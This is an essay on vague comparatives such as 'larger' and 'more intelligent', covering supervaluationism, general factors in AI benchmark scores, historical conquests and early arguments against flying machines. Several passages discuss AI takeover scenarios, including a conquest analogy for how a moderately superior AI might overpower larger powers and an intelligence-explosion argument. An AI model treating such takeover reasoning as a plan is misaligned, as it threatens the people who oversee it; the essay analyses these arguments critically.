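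The parody also argues that no machine could be larger than that machine and a person together. This mirrors the serious argument that AI will always work best as a partner, so people with machines will stay ahead of machines alone. A footnote recommends research on attaching size-enhancing machines to the human body and suggests that existing work on stilts is promising, presumably as a joke about connecting brains to computers.

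The mock proof's premise is true of size, because a ship with a sailor on board weighs more than the ship alone, but that doesn't make the sailor as large as the ship. With ability, even the premise is doubtful, because skills don't add up as weights do. For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Today the human partner adds little and can do harm by overruling the machine. A team of a person and a machine may also be the danger, if the person is a criminal.

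In the proof from the "hard problem of largeness", the authors grant that a machine might be physically large but object that it could never be large in the deeper sense of "living large". This parodies the objection that a machine might behave intelligently without really understanding or experiencing anything. Whether it would is a serious question in the philosophy of mind, but it concerns a different sense of "intelligent". A ship can crush a rowing boat without being "larger than life". The remaining proofs appeal to the complexity of the human body, an evolved fear of big people, and a blend of quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem, and have less to do with definitions.

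### True on every reading

Philosophers have a theory that explains why "a bus is larger than a person" is a safe thing to say. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed roughly that a vague sentence is true if it is true for all ways of making it completely precise. It is false if it is false for all of them, and otherwise it is neither. The theory is known as supervaluationism. For comparisons of size, let $R$ be the set of acceptable readings of "larger", each of which supplies a measure $m$. Then

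$$x \text{ is larger than } y \text{ on every reading if } m(x) > m(y) \text{ for every } m \in R.$$

Suppose the acceptable readings of "larger" are greater height, greater mass and greater volume. The volume of a hollow object can include the air inside or only the solid material. The table gives rough figures for a person, an aluminium lamp post 12 centimetres across with walls 3 millimetres thick, and a large container ship without its cargo.

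| | Person | Hollow lamp post | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.7 m | 8 m | 60 m |
| Mass | 70 kg | 24 kg | 50,000 tonnes |
| Volume, with the air inside | 70 litres | 90 litres | 700 million litres |
| Volume, material only | 70 litres | 9 litres | 6 million litres |

The ship is larger than the person by every measure in the table, so a swimmer doesn't have to choose a measure before getting out of its way. The lamp post is taller than the person and takes up more space if the air counts, but it is lighter and contains less material. "The lamp post is larger than a person" is therefore true on some acceptable readings and false on others, and more careful measurement would not settle this borderline case.

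The argument depends heavily on which measures count as "acceptable". The parody is right that there are infinitely many measures and that some rank the person above the ship. For example, the person has the greater ratio of height to length, because a person is several times as tall as they are wide, while the ship is much longer than it is tall. But "larger" does not mean "more upright". The formula with the logarithm, if it means $\log(\text{girth}) \times \text{height}^2$, isn't a measure of size at all, because its rankings change with the units. In centimetres, it makes the lamp post larger than a person with a 90-centimetre waist. In metres, it makes the lamp post smaller, because both girths are less than one and their logarithms are negative.

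Some readings are harder to accept or reject. An estate agent might count floor space as size, and a physicist might not. Fine recognised that vagueness can recur in this way, so that a word has borderline cases of its borderline cases. In practice, a cautious speaker can add the doubtful reading and check whether the claim still holds, as it does for the ship when floor space is included. But each extra reading is another way for the claim to fail, and a speaker who admits every reading that anyone could think of will be unable to claim anything.

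The reading also has to stay the same throughout a sentence. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line puts the blob on both sides. In the same way, "the lamp post is both larger and smaller than a person" is false on every reading, although each half is true on some readings. An argument breaks this rule if it takes "larger" to mean "taller" in one premise and "heavier" in the next. Müller and Cannon allege the same kind of equivocation about "intelligence".

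It matters little whether "large" is vague or has several meanings. Fine compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of one another and a vague one to an unfinished picture, but gives both much the same test for truth. The linguist Christopher Kennedy suggested that "large", applied to cities, has separate uses for population and for sprawl. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden say that it can also have a single use that weighs both. On either view, a city with more people and more land than another is larger.

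The disagreement is sharper over cases like the lamp post. Klein's *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives* (1980) contrasts "taller", which always ranks two people or makes them equal, with "cleverer", which may not. Suppose Sue is better with numbers, Dick is better at handling people, both skills matter, and there is no accepted way to weigh them. Klein holds that "Sue is cleverer than Dick" then has no truth value. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that one of the two must be at least as clever as the other, though it may be vague which. On either view, an employer who needs an accountant should ask who is better with numbers rather than who is cleverer.

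The test gives an odd result for one kind of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of childhood. On any exact definition of "child", a person has a last day as a child. So "there is a last day of childhood" is true on every reading, although each reading picks a different day and supervaluationists don't believe in a sharp boundary. The same could happen with "there will be a first day on which a machine is more intelligent than people". If machines overtake people on different abilities in different years, the sentence could be true on every reading without there being any one day that a government could identify as the first. A plan that begins "on the day when AI becomes superintelligent" therefore needs a more exact trigger, even if everyone agrees that such a day will come.

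### The betterness explosion

A loose word can also make a silly forecast sound reasonable, as the economist Robin Hanson showed in his 2011 blog post *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagines that someone discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, the discoverer has a much better theory and might use it to start a better business, get better at winning elections, or build a better army and conquer the world. Hanson mockingly concludes that it seems very important for the first person who discovers the theory to be nice.

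Hanson is arguing against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine with a good theory of intelligence makes itself more intelligent, gets better at doing so, and within days or weeks can do almost anything. He thinks that people who fear this use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. On his view, an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, not one capability called intelligence. Making it smarter overall means improving many different things, and there is usually no quick way to do that.

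Every step of the mock forecast uses the word "better", which makes it easy to miss that the subject keeps changing. Being better at telling jokes and being better at commanding an army have little in common except that people want both. One difference with size is that its measures don't depend on what anyone wants. A ship weighs the same for its owner and for a swimmer in its path, but a better lock is good for a householder and bad for a burglar. If the readings of "better" include what is better for each person affected, hardly anything will be better on every reading.

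Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary speakers notice this difference. Solt (2015), in *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, showed 91 people short dialogues in which two speakers disagreed about a comparison, such as which of two men was shorter or which sneakers were uglier. For each dialogue, the participants said whether only one speaker could be right or it was a matter of opinion. The dialogues covered 35 adjectives. Participants mostly treated disputes about "taller", "older" and "more expensive" as factual, and disputes about "better", "more beautiful" and "more intelligent" as matters of opinion.

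That result favours Hanson only somewhat. Solt suggests that a comparison can seem subjective because it combines several separately measurable things or because it requires a value judgement. "Intelligent" could belong with "good" for the first reason alone, since she lists mathematical ability, verbal ability, spatial reasoning and people skills among its components. The experiment also provides little evidence about clear cases. People who call it a matter of opinion which of two colleagues is more intelligent may not say the same of a colleague and a goldfish. Solt did not test "larger", which has more measures than "taller".

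The other difference is that the measures of size tend to rise together. If someone builds a statue twice as tall in the same shape and material, its volume and mass both increase eightfold. Betterness doesn't work this way, since a person who learns to tell better jokes doesn't usually become a better general. Hanson's comparison works to the extent that intelligence is like betterness in this respect, and we can't tell whether it is from the word alone.

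Hanson allows that stopping a drug that has left someone hardly able to think can improve many of their abilities at once. He regards this as a special case because it removes an artificial restriction, but computers may have other ways to improve many abilities together. A program that runs on a machine ten times as fast can do all its thinking in a tenth of the time, and this speedup doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Developers have also improved language models at many tasks at once by making them larger and training them on more text. This weakens Hanson's claim that broad improvement is very hard, but it doesn't restore the story in which one machine takes over the world within weeks, because the improvements in language models took years and a great deal of money.

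The two parodies are consistent because they attack different claims. Garfinkel and colleagues defend the idea that one thing could be larger or more intelligent than another. *The Betterness Explosion* attacks the idea that a single quantity drives its own growth. Hanson separates that idea from the expectation that many future creatures will be more mentally capable than us in many ways. He doesn't call an intelligence explosion impossible, but he wants clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists before he takes the fear very seriously. That is a reasonable request, and a definition of "intelligence" would not satisfy it.

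### Ships, lamp posts and AI

The mock proof that machines can't be larger than people is funny because large machines exist. Nobody has seen a machine that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, so the parody can't show that one is possible. "Faster than light" is a meaningful comparison, but as far as physicists know, no machine will ever satisfy it. Garfinkel didn't think exposing bad objections was enough to establish the danger. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he would want much better analysis of the arguments before urging people already doing good work to switch to AI.

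The parody also does not show that powerful AI is near. Its last footnote explains why the authors argue that supersized machines are impossible, rather than just unlikely to be built soon. Many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that they are unlikely soon, the authors write, but think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events, an outlook that has also led people to support pandemic preparedness and seatbelts. The joke makes a fair point about risk, since a driver who will almost certainly arrive safely still has good reason to wear a seatbelt. "Probably not soon" is therefore a poor reply to someone who asks for precautions that take little money or effort, though it is a much better reply to someone who asks for burdensome ones.

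Whether a machine is larger than a person also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A container ship is larger than a person on every reading, yet it usually delivers its cargo without hurting anyone. A lamp post is a borderline case, but it can still kill someone by falling over. To judge that danger, we need to know the post's weight and how far it will fall, not whether it is larger than a person overall.

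An AI system that is better than people at some things and worse at others is like the lamp post. "More intelligent than people" is true of it on some acceptable readings and false on others, so it is more useful to ask which abilities a particular harm requires. A system that is excellent at finding flaws in software could be dangerous to a bank even if it is hopeless at running a shop.

A borderline case can also become a clear one. If someone fills the lamp post with concrete, it will weigh about 220 kilograms and contain 90 litres of solid material. It will then be larger than the person by every measure in the table, though no taller than before. An AI system could likewise become more intelligent than people on every reading by improving only where it is behind.

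## When does a loose word name a real capability that predicts outcomes?

A comparison that is true on every reading of a loose word is safe to rely on, but in most comparisons between people, armies or AI systems, one side is ahead on most things and behind on a few. A loose word can still be useful in these cases if the abilities it covers vary together, so that whoever is ahead on one is usually ahead on the others, and if those abilities as a whole predict results that people care about.

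Whether the features behind a word vary together is a separate test from whether the word predicts outcomes. The lengths of a person's left and right feet vary together almost perfectly, but "big-footed" predicts little except shoe size. A mountain rescuer might score climbing routes by adding up points for steepness, loose rock and distance from a hospital. These features need not vary together, yet the total might predict deaths quite well. Someone warning about a capability that nobody has fully seen needs a word that passes both tests, because she has to infer the hidden abilities from the visible ones and then show that the hidden ones would matter.

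### Explaining a victory afterwards

A word can seem to predict results when it only explains them afterwards. The forum writer XiXiDu makes this complaint about "intelligence" in *The Futility of Intelligence* and suggests replacing the word with "magic". "The AI will take control by using its superior intelligence" then becomes "the AI will take control by using magic", and XiXiDu thinks the reader knows just as much as before.

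One reader replied that the word does rule out some explanations. If General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win them through luck, larger numbers or superior technology. Another reader asked how anyone could tell. A general with no special talent who has an even chance in each battle will win four in a row one time in sixteen. Suppose one general in a hundred is a genius who always wins. Among 1,600 generals, 16 are geniuses, and 99 of the other 1,584 will win their first four battles by luck. A general with four straight victories therefore has only a 14% chance of being a genius.

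The solution is to look for evidence outside the battles, such as the general's record in war games or at military college. That evidence helps only if skill in those settings is correlated with skill in war. If skill in war games were unrelated to skill in war, his record in them would not change the 14%.

### Bundles of correlations

Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) treats concepts in general as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and much else. People use one word for all of these claims because they are probably either all true or all false. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win the boxing match and the other might lift more. Alexander accepts that if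 arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win fights, people could fairly abandon the concept of strength.

He thinks "intelligence" holds together about as well. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72. The grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. To see what these figures mean, pick two people at random and ask how often the one who is ahead on the first measure is also ahead on the second. If the scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the answer is

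$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 76% for the two halves of the SAT and 77% for the two hands. A coin toss would give 50%. The correlation is strong enough to justify a word, but about one pair in four goes the other way. Alexander gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. It is impressive that a man known for chess came out in the top 1% overall, and also surprising that the best chess player in the world came out no higher.

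These figures describe people, who have similar brains and take similar lessons at school. Machines need not be like this. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician but can't write a sentence. The SAT figures show that "intelligence" is a useful word for comparing people, but we have to measure machines to find out whether it is useful for comparing them too.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that people could argue about self-improving machines without first defining intelligence. His argument depends on two conditions. First, some capacity $G$ must be able to amplify itself, meaning that a system with more $G$ than we have can build a system with still more. $G$ might be skill at designing AI systems, which is much narrower than intelligence. Second, a capacity $H$ that people care about, such as the ability to do science, must rise with $G$. If both conditions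 hold, a runaway increase in $G$ will bring a large increase in $H$.

This replaces a dispute about a word with two hard questions of fact: whether $G$ keeps growing, and whether $H$ keeps growing with it far beyond the range anyone has observed. Chalmers needs the answer to both to be yes. In Alexander's example of amplification, a person strong enough to open a very tight lid on a box of steroids can take them and become stronger, but the process stops when the box is empty. Correlations also often fail at extremes. Tall people are better at basketball, but someone four metres tall might have trouble running.

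### Do the abilities of AI systems vary together?

To find out, researchers make a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. They then look for a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation across the columns. One method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the largest share of the variation. If there are $K$ benchmarks and each pair has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

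$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, because each accounts for a fifth of the variation. Five benchmarks with correlations of 0.71 would give 77%.

Early studies disagreed about whether benchmark scores reflect one general factor or several. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that found separate factors across 29 models. The largest, "comprehension", explained 33% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Ilić and Gignac then studied 591 models and found a factor that affected every benchmark. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, along with some patterns that factor doesn't explain. For example, models that did unusually well on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test that penalises popular misconceptions.

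Two analyses reach similar conclusions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor behind ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used fewer models but followed them over time.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
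| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with full data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, newest models only | 4 | 4 | 64% |

For comparison, the largest factor in human test scores typically explains 40–60% of the variance. The 90% figure is partly a result of models improving over time. Later models do better than early ones on all kinds of tests, so their scores would rise together even if developers had worked on each ability separately. The 77% that remains after Krakauer removes this trend is better evidence that the abilities go together.

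Krakauer takes the fall to 64% among the newest models as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised. He may be right, but he warns that four models are too few to confirm it. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

A general factor also describes only the tests that went into it. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of the disagreement between studies to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. None measures persuasion or deception, which matter a great deal to someone worried about losing control of AI.

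Whether such a person can infer the untested abilities from the tested ones depends on why the scores are correlated. Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI describes two possibilities in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

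If a single general ability underlies many skills, a model that becomes excellent at mathematics and programming will probably become good at manipulating people too, even if nobody trained it to. If its skills instead depend on what developers pay to train, their training budgets might be a better warning of that risk than the model's test scores.

Burnham found some weak evidence for the contingent world. The largest component of his data explained about half of the variation, and a second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at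 advanced mathematics. Both worlds probably contain some truth, since general training on text did improve many abilities at once.

### Does the overall score predict anything?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to put the general ability of AI models on one scale. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and few models have taken all of them. Suppose that models A and B both took an easy test, while B and C both took a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C although they never took the same test. The index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$, and fits them so that

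$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

is as close as possible to the scores that models really got. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it.

The index ranks ability, but equal steps on it aren't necessarily equal increases in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in cleverness as going from 115 to 130. So a chart of the index can show that progress has continued, but not how fast ability has grown in any deeper sense.

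A general score predicts other test scores well. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 questions. They built a statistical model with one general ability and several narrower ones, and used it to choose questions for a new AI model. After 16 answers, they could predict the new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Their main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering, which now include the strongest models. A preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

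Some evidence also covers longer tasks. The organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chrisg777's summary of the paper behind the index, reports that single benchmarks mostly tracked METR's estimates less well than the combined score did. The median single benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation. Some did better than the combined score, but they shared so few models with METR's data that this was probably chance.

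Real work is a harder test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models, which top the index, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

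The index's ranking carried over to the work to some extent, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October and was also one of the two best at the work. But the score was not enough to tell whether the best model could do the job. Hong and colleagues give several reasons for this gap. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, they set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by what people can do, and some developers train their models for the test. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a model could run a dangerous project from start to finish.

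### Why the word gets less useful up close

Small differences in an overall score are weak evidence about particular abilities. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Some small differences may not even be real. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that such rankings contain a good deal of measurement noise.

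The unevenness is more striking when models are compared with people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave AI models a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid looking again in a box known to be empty. People who could see a record of their earlier moves scored 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, also had the full record but scored 0.63 when the boxes appeared only as a picture. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. Performance on this and two other psychological tests still rose with the models' average on standard benchmarks (the correlation was 0.86 across ten models), so the weakness was an exception to a general pattern.

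Newer models have odder gaps in their abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on the blog One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. The model chose a good question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the result was close to a real contribution. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He calls the model "almost" AGI, by a definition that already leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

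Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that this unevenness has ruined "AGI" as a term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the word was a roughly accurate pointer to where AI was heading. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have satisfied every definition at about the same time. Instead it has satisfied some and is nowhere near others, so serious people can say AGI has arrived while others put it ten years away. Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that could keep its own power stations and chip factories running without people. She thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful term because AI is far enough from it.

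A simple model supports her point about distance. Suppose a system's score on each task is its general level plus a random, task-specific quirk with a standard deviation of 1. If the quirks follow a bell curve and one system's general level is higher by $d$, its chance of winning at a given task is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 0.5, it wins a given task 64% of the time and has about a 1% chance of winning all of ten tasks. With a lead of 3 and quirks of the same size, it wins a given task 98% of the time and has an 84% chance of winning all ten. A large enough lead therefore makes it likely that "better" is true on every reading, or nearly every one, whereas with a small lead the answer depends heavily on the choice of task.

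Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about AI safety, has a different complaint about the word "intelligence." His blog post, AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, treats intelligence as a resource for solving problems, not a being. People use the word for both a child's ability to learn and an adult's ability to do things. These abilities go together in most people, but AI developers can separate them by training a system, testing it and then deploying it in a fixed form. They can also copy a system millions of times, or combine one that sees with another that writes. Drexler regards such systems as a pool of resources and sees no sign that they will merge into a single entity with a will of its own.

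If Drexler is right, "a superintelligence will want to survive" is a claim about goals as well as ability, because a pool of resources need not want anything. That is a good reason to assess capability and goals separately. The capability could still be dangerous, since a government or a criminal could use the pool against other people. Drexler also expected autonomous agents to add surprisingly little value, because other ways of organising AI would be just as capable and easier to manage. Developers have since put a great deal of effort into agents, so people may not choose the more manageable form.

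### Superior technology

The same two tests apply to "superior technology", although armies have no standard set of benchmarks. The term does reasonably well on the first test when the gap is wide, because technological advantages tend to come together. People who can make good steel, for example, can use it for swords, armour, tools and ship fittings. The Aztecs were a partial exception. They had no steel, horses or ocean-going ships, but their capital was larger than any city in Spain, and farmers fed it partly from gardens they had built in a lake. A traveller who judged technology by city planning might have ranked the Aztecs above the Spanish.

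The phrase has problems with the second test, prediction. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains how the military analyst Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory in his 2004 book *Military Power*. Some theories attribute victory to having more soldiers or money, some to better technology, and others to "force employment", the way an army uses what it has. Biddle thought the study of war rested on weak evidence, and he set out to compare the theories.

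He began with three battles that seemed to favour his opponents' explanations. In 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines on the Somme, in 1944 the British failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood, and in 1991 an American-led coalition routed the Iraqi army. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, reports that force employment explained all three better than numbers or technology did. It also did better in his statistical analysis and computer simulations. Goodwood is perhaps the clearest case, because the British had many more tanks than the Germans and heavy bombers to open the way, and still did not get through.

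Biddle argues that modern firepower is deadly to troops in the open and much less so to troops who spread out, hide and move under covering fire. Better weapons therefore widen the gap between armies that know how to do this and armies that don't. In 1991 the coalition's tanks could hit targets from very far away, and some Iraqi crews made their own tanks easier to hit by piling sand around them. The piles stood out against the flat desert and gave no protection.

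Wars might also make technology look less important than it is, because a government that faces a hopelessly superior enemy often gives in, as Denmark did within hours when Germany invaded in 1940. Long wars with heavy losses, which provide much of the evidence, are more likely when each side thinks it has a chance, so the widest gaps leave fewer battles to study. This is a bit like comparing AI models released in the same month, where the general factor has little variation to explain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its benchmarks, whose median rank correlation is 0.73. Models released many years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so covering a long period makes benchmarks look more alike.

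Kokotajlo studied conquests at the other end of the range, where the technological gap was wide. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with some 500 soldiers. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although a large Inca army was camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, took the trading city of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest lead in technology, combined with experience and cunning, can be enough for a small group to defeat a much larger power. He suggests that a moderately superior AI might be able to do something similar.

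Historians object that the small group was seldom alone. The historian Matthew Restall calls it a myth that a handful of Spaniards carried out the conquest by themselves. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés first and then joined him. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He had the same swords, horses and guns when he lost the city as when he entered it. He retook it in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of the inhabitants and their new ruler. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, which an earlier epidemic may have helped to cause by killing the previous emperor.

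Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But he too had local help, and the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the Portuguese kept their ports largely because the great Asian land powers did not much care about the sea. In 1521 a Chinese fleet beat the Portuguese near what is now Hong Kong.

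Kokotajlo's three cases are also all successes, so they show that a small force with better technology can overthrow an empire, but not how often it will. Other expeditions with much the same technology as Cortés failed. Juan Ponce de León tried to settle Florida in 1521, and the people who lived there fatally wounded him. Of roughly 300 men who marched inland under Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, four survived.

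The details would have been hard to guess in advance. Someone who insisted on defining "superior technology" in 1519 might well have chosen guns, the most novel and alarming thing the Spaniards carried. Handguns probably mattered less than horses and steel armour. In the final siege, the thirteen small warships that Cortés had built for the lake around the Aztec capital may have mattered more than either. A general who relied on an exact definition could have prepared for the wrong weapon, though it would have been useful to a spy deciding what to steal.

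When the gap is large, "superior technology" usually predicts heavy losses for the weaker side in open battle. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than ten thousand of its opponents and lost fewer than fifty men. But at Isandlwana in 1879, a Zulu army armed mostly with spears destroyed a British force with rifles and field guns. Superior technology also doesn't guarantee winning a war. American-led forces had aircraft, satellites and drones in Afghanistan for twenty years, and the Taliban took power again as those forces left.

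When the gap is small, the phrase predicts very little, and an analyst does better to ask about training, supplies and which weapons will be used against each other. The townspeople on the coast face a large gap, so they can infer that they should not fight the strangers on the beach. But whether the strangers will still rule the town in ten years depends a good deal on what the neighbouring towns do.

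## How reliable were calculations that large machines could not work?

The 2017 piece about supersized machines is a parody, but serious scientists have used calculations to argue that large machines could not fly, cross the Atlantic under steam or carry explosives 200 miles as rockets. The sceptics were wrong in all three disputes, although they were usually more exact than their opponents, who might have only a loose goal, such as "a machine that flies a person". These cases are famous because the sceptics lost, so we can't use them to estimate how often such calculations fail, but they help to show where the mistakes came in.

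### Flying machines

In 1888 the American geologist Joseph LeConte argued that nobody would ever build a true flying machine. Newspapers spread his argument, and one reprint, Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*, gives it roughly like this:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Nature has had ages to pass this limit and has failed.
2. A bird is far more efficient than any machine we can hope to make, so the limit for machines is no higher.
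3. A flying machine with its fuel and an engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.
4. Therefore a machine that lifts, supports and propels itself is physically impossible.

Premise 3 was true. The aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. Premise 1 is close to the truth for living birds, although fossil hunters later found flying reptiles that probably weighed several times as much. The argument fails at premise 2, which treats the best that animals can do as a limit on machines. The same reasoning would imply that no vehicle can weigh more than an elephant, but many locomotives already did in 1888.

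Engineers soon had figures that counted against premise 2. Octave Chanute (1894), in the *Conclusion* of *Progress in Flying Machines*, estimated that a bird in ordinary flight has about 20 pounds of flight muscle for each horsepower, though it can briefly produce much more power at takeoff. The lightest steam engines of 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but by 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower.

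The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a better argument, based on scaling rather than on what birds can do. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he compared two flying machines, identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger one weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area to hold it up. In an article of October 1903, which a newspaper summarised as *The Prospects for Flying*, he described an inventor whose machine fits into a matchbox and can carry a button. If the inventor doubles its size, it may carry two or three buttons, but not more than four. Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be built by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

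It is easy to work out how much an exact copy suffers from being larger. If $l$ is its length, its weight $W$ grows as $l^3$ and its wing area $S$ as $l^2$. At a given wing angle, lift is proportional to $S v^2$, where $v$ is the speed. Lift has to equal weight in level flight, so

$$v^2 \propto \frac{W}{S} \propto l, \qquad v \propto \sqrt{l}.$$

The power needed is air resistance times speed. Chanute gives a formula in which the resistance that comes from holding up the weight is a fixed fraction of that weight at a given angle, and the resistance of the hull grows in the same proportion. The power $P$ therefore follows

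$$P \propto W v \propto l^{3.5}, \qquad \frac{P}{W} \propto \sqrt{l}.$$

| | Original | Copy twice as long | Copy four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Wing area | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Speed needed to stay up | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Power needed | 1 | 11 | 128 |
| Power needed per unit of weight | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

Newcomb thought that an engine twice as long would give more than four but less than eight times the power. An engine four times as long would then give between 16 and 64 times the power, but the machine would need 128 times.

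The relation between weight and wing area also fits real animals surprisingly well. The 1869 Scientific American article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reports measurements by a Frenchman named de Lucy. An Australian crane weighed 339 times as much as a sparrow, and the sparrow had 7 times as much wing area for its weight. If the crane were an exact enlargement of the sparrow, the ratio would be the cube root of 339, or 6.97. The crane weighed three million times as much as a gnat, so the predicted ratio was 144, and de Lucy found 140. Some pairs fit badly. A gnat had 14 times as much wing area for its weight as a stag beetle, nearly double the prediction.

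So Newcomb had the law right, but his conclusion held only if the larger machine was a scaled-up copy of the smaller one. Chanute knew the same law and treated it as advice to designers to build the smallest machine that could carry a person. The Wrights' aeroplane was not a scaled-up bird. It weighed hundreds of times as much as a duck but had more wing for its weight, about 0.68 square feet per pound compared with Chanute's figure of 0.44 for a male duck.

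Newcomb had considered making the parts of a large machine thinner, but thought they would then be too weak. He wrote that there might be hope if a sheet of metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick could be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet that size weighs only slightly more than a ton, but it would flop about. The Wrights made their wings stiff by the way they arranged the parts. They stretched cloth over wooden ribs, put one wing above the other, and braced the pair with struts and wires like a bridge. Chanute, who had built railway bridges, had already tried this design on a glider in 1896.

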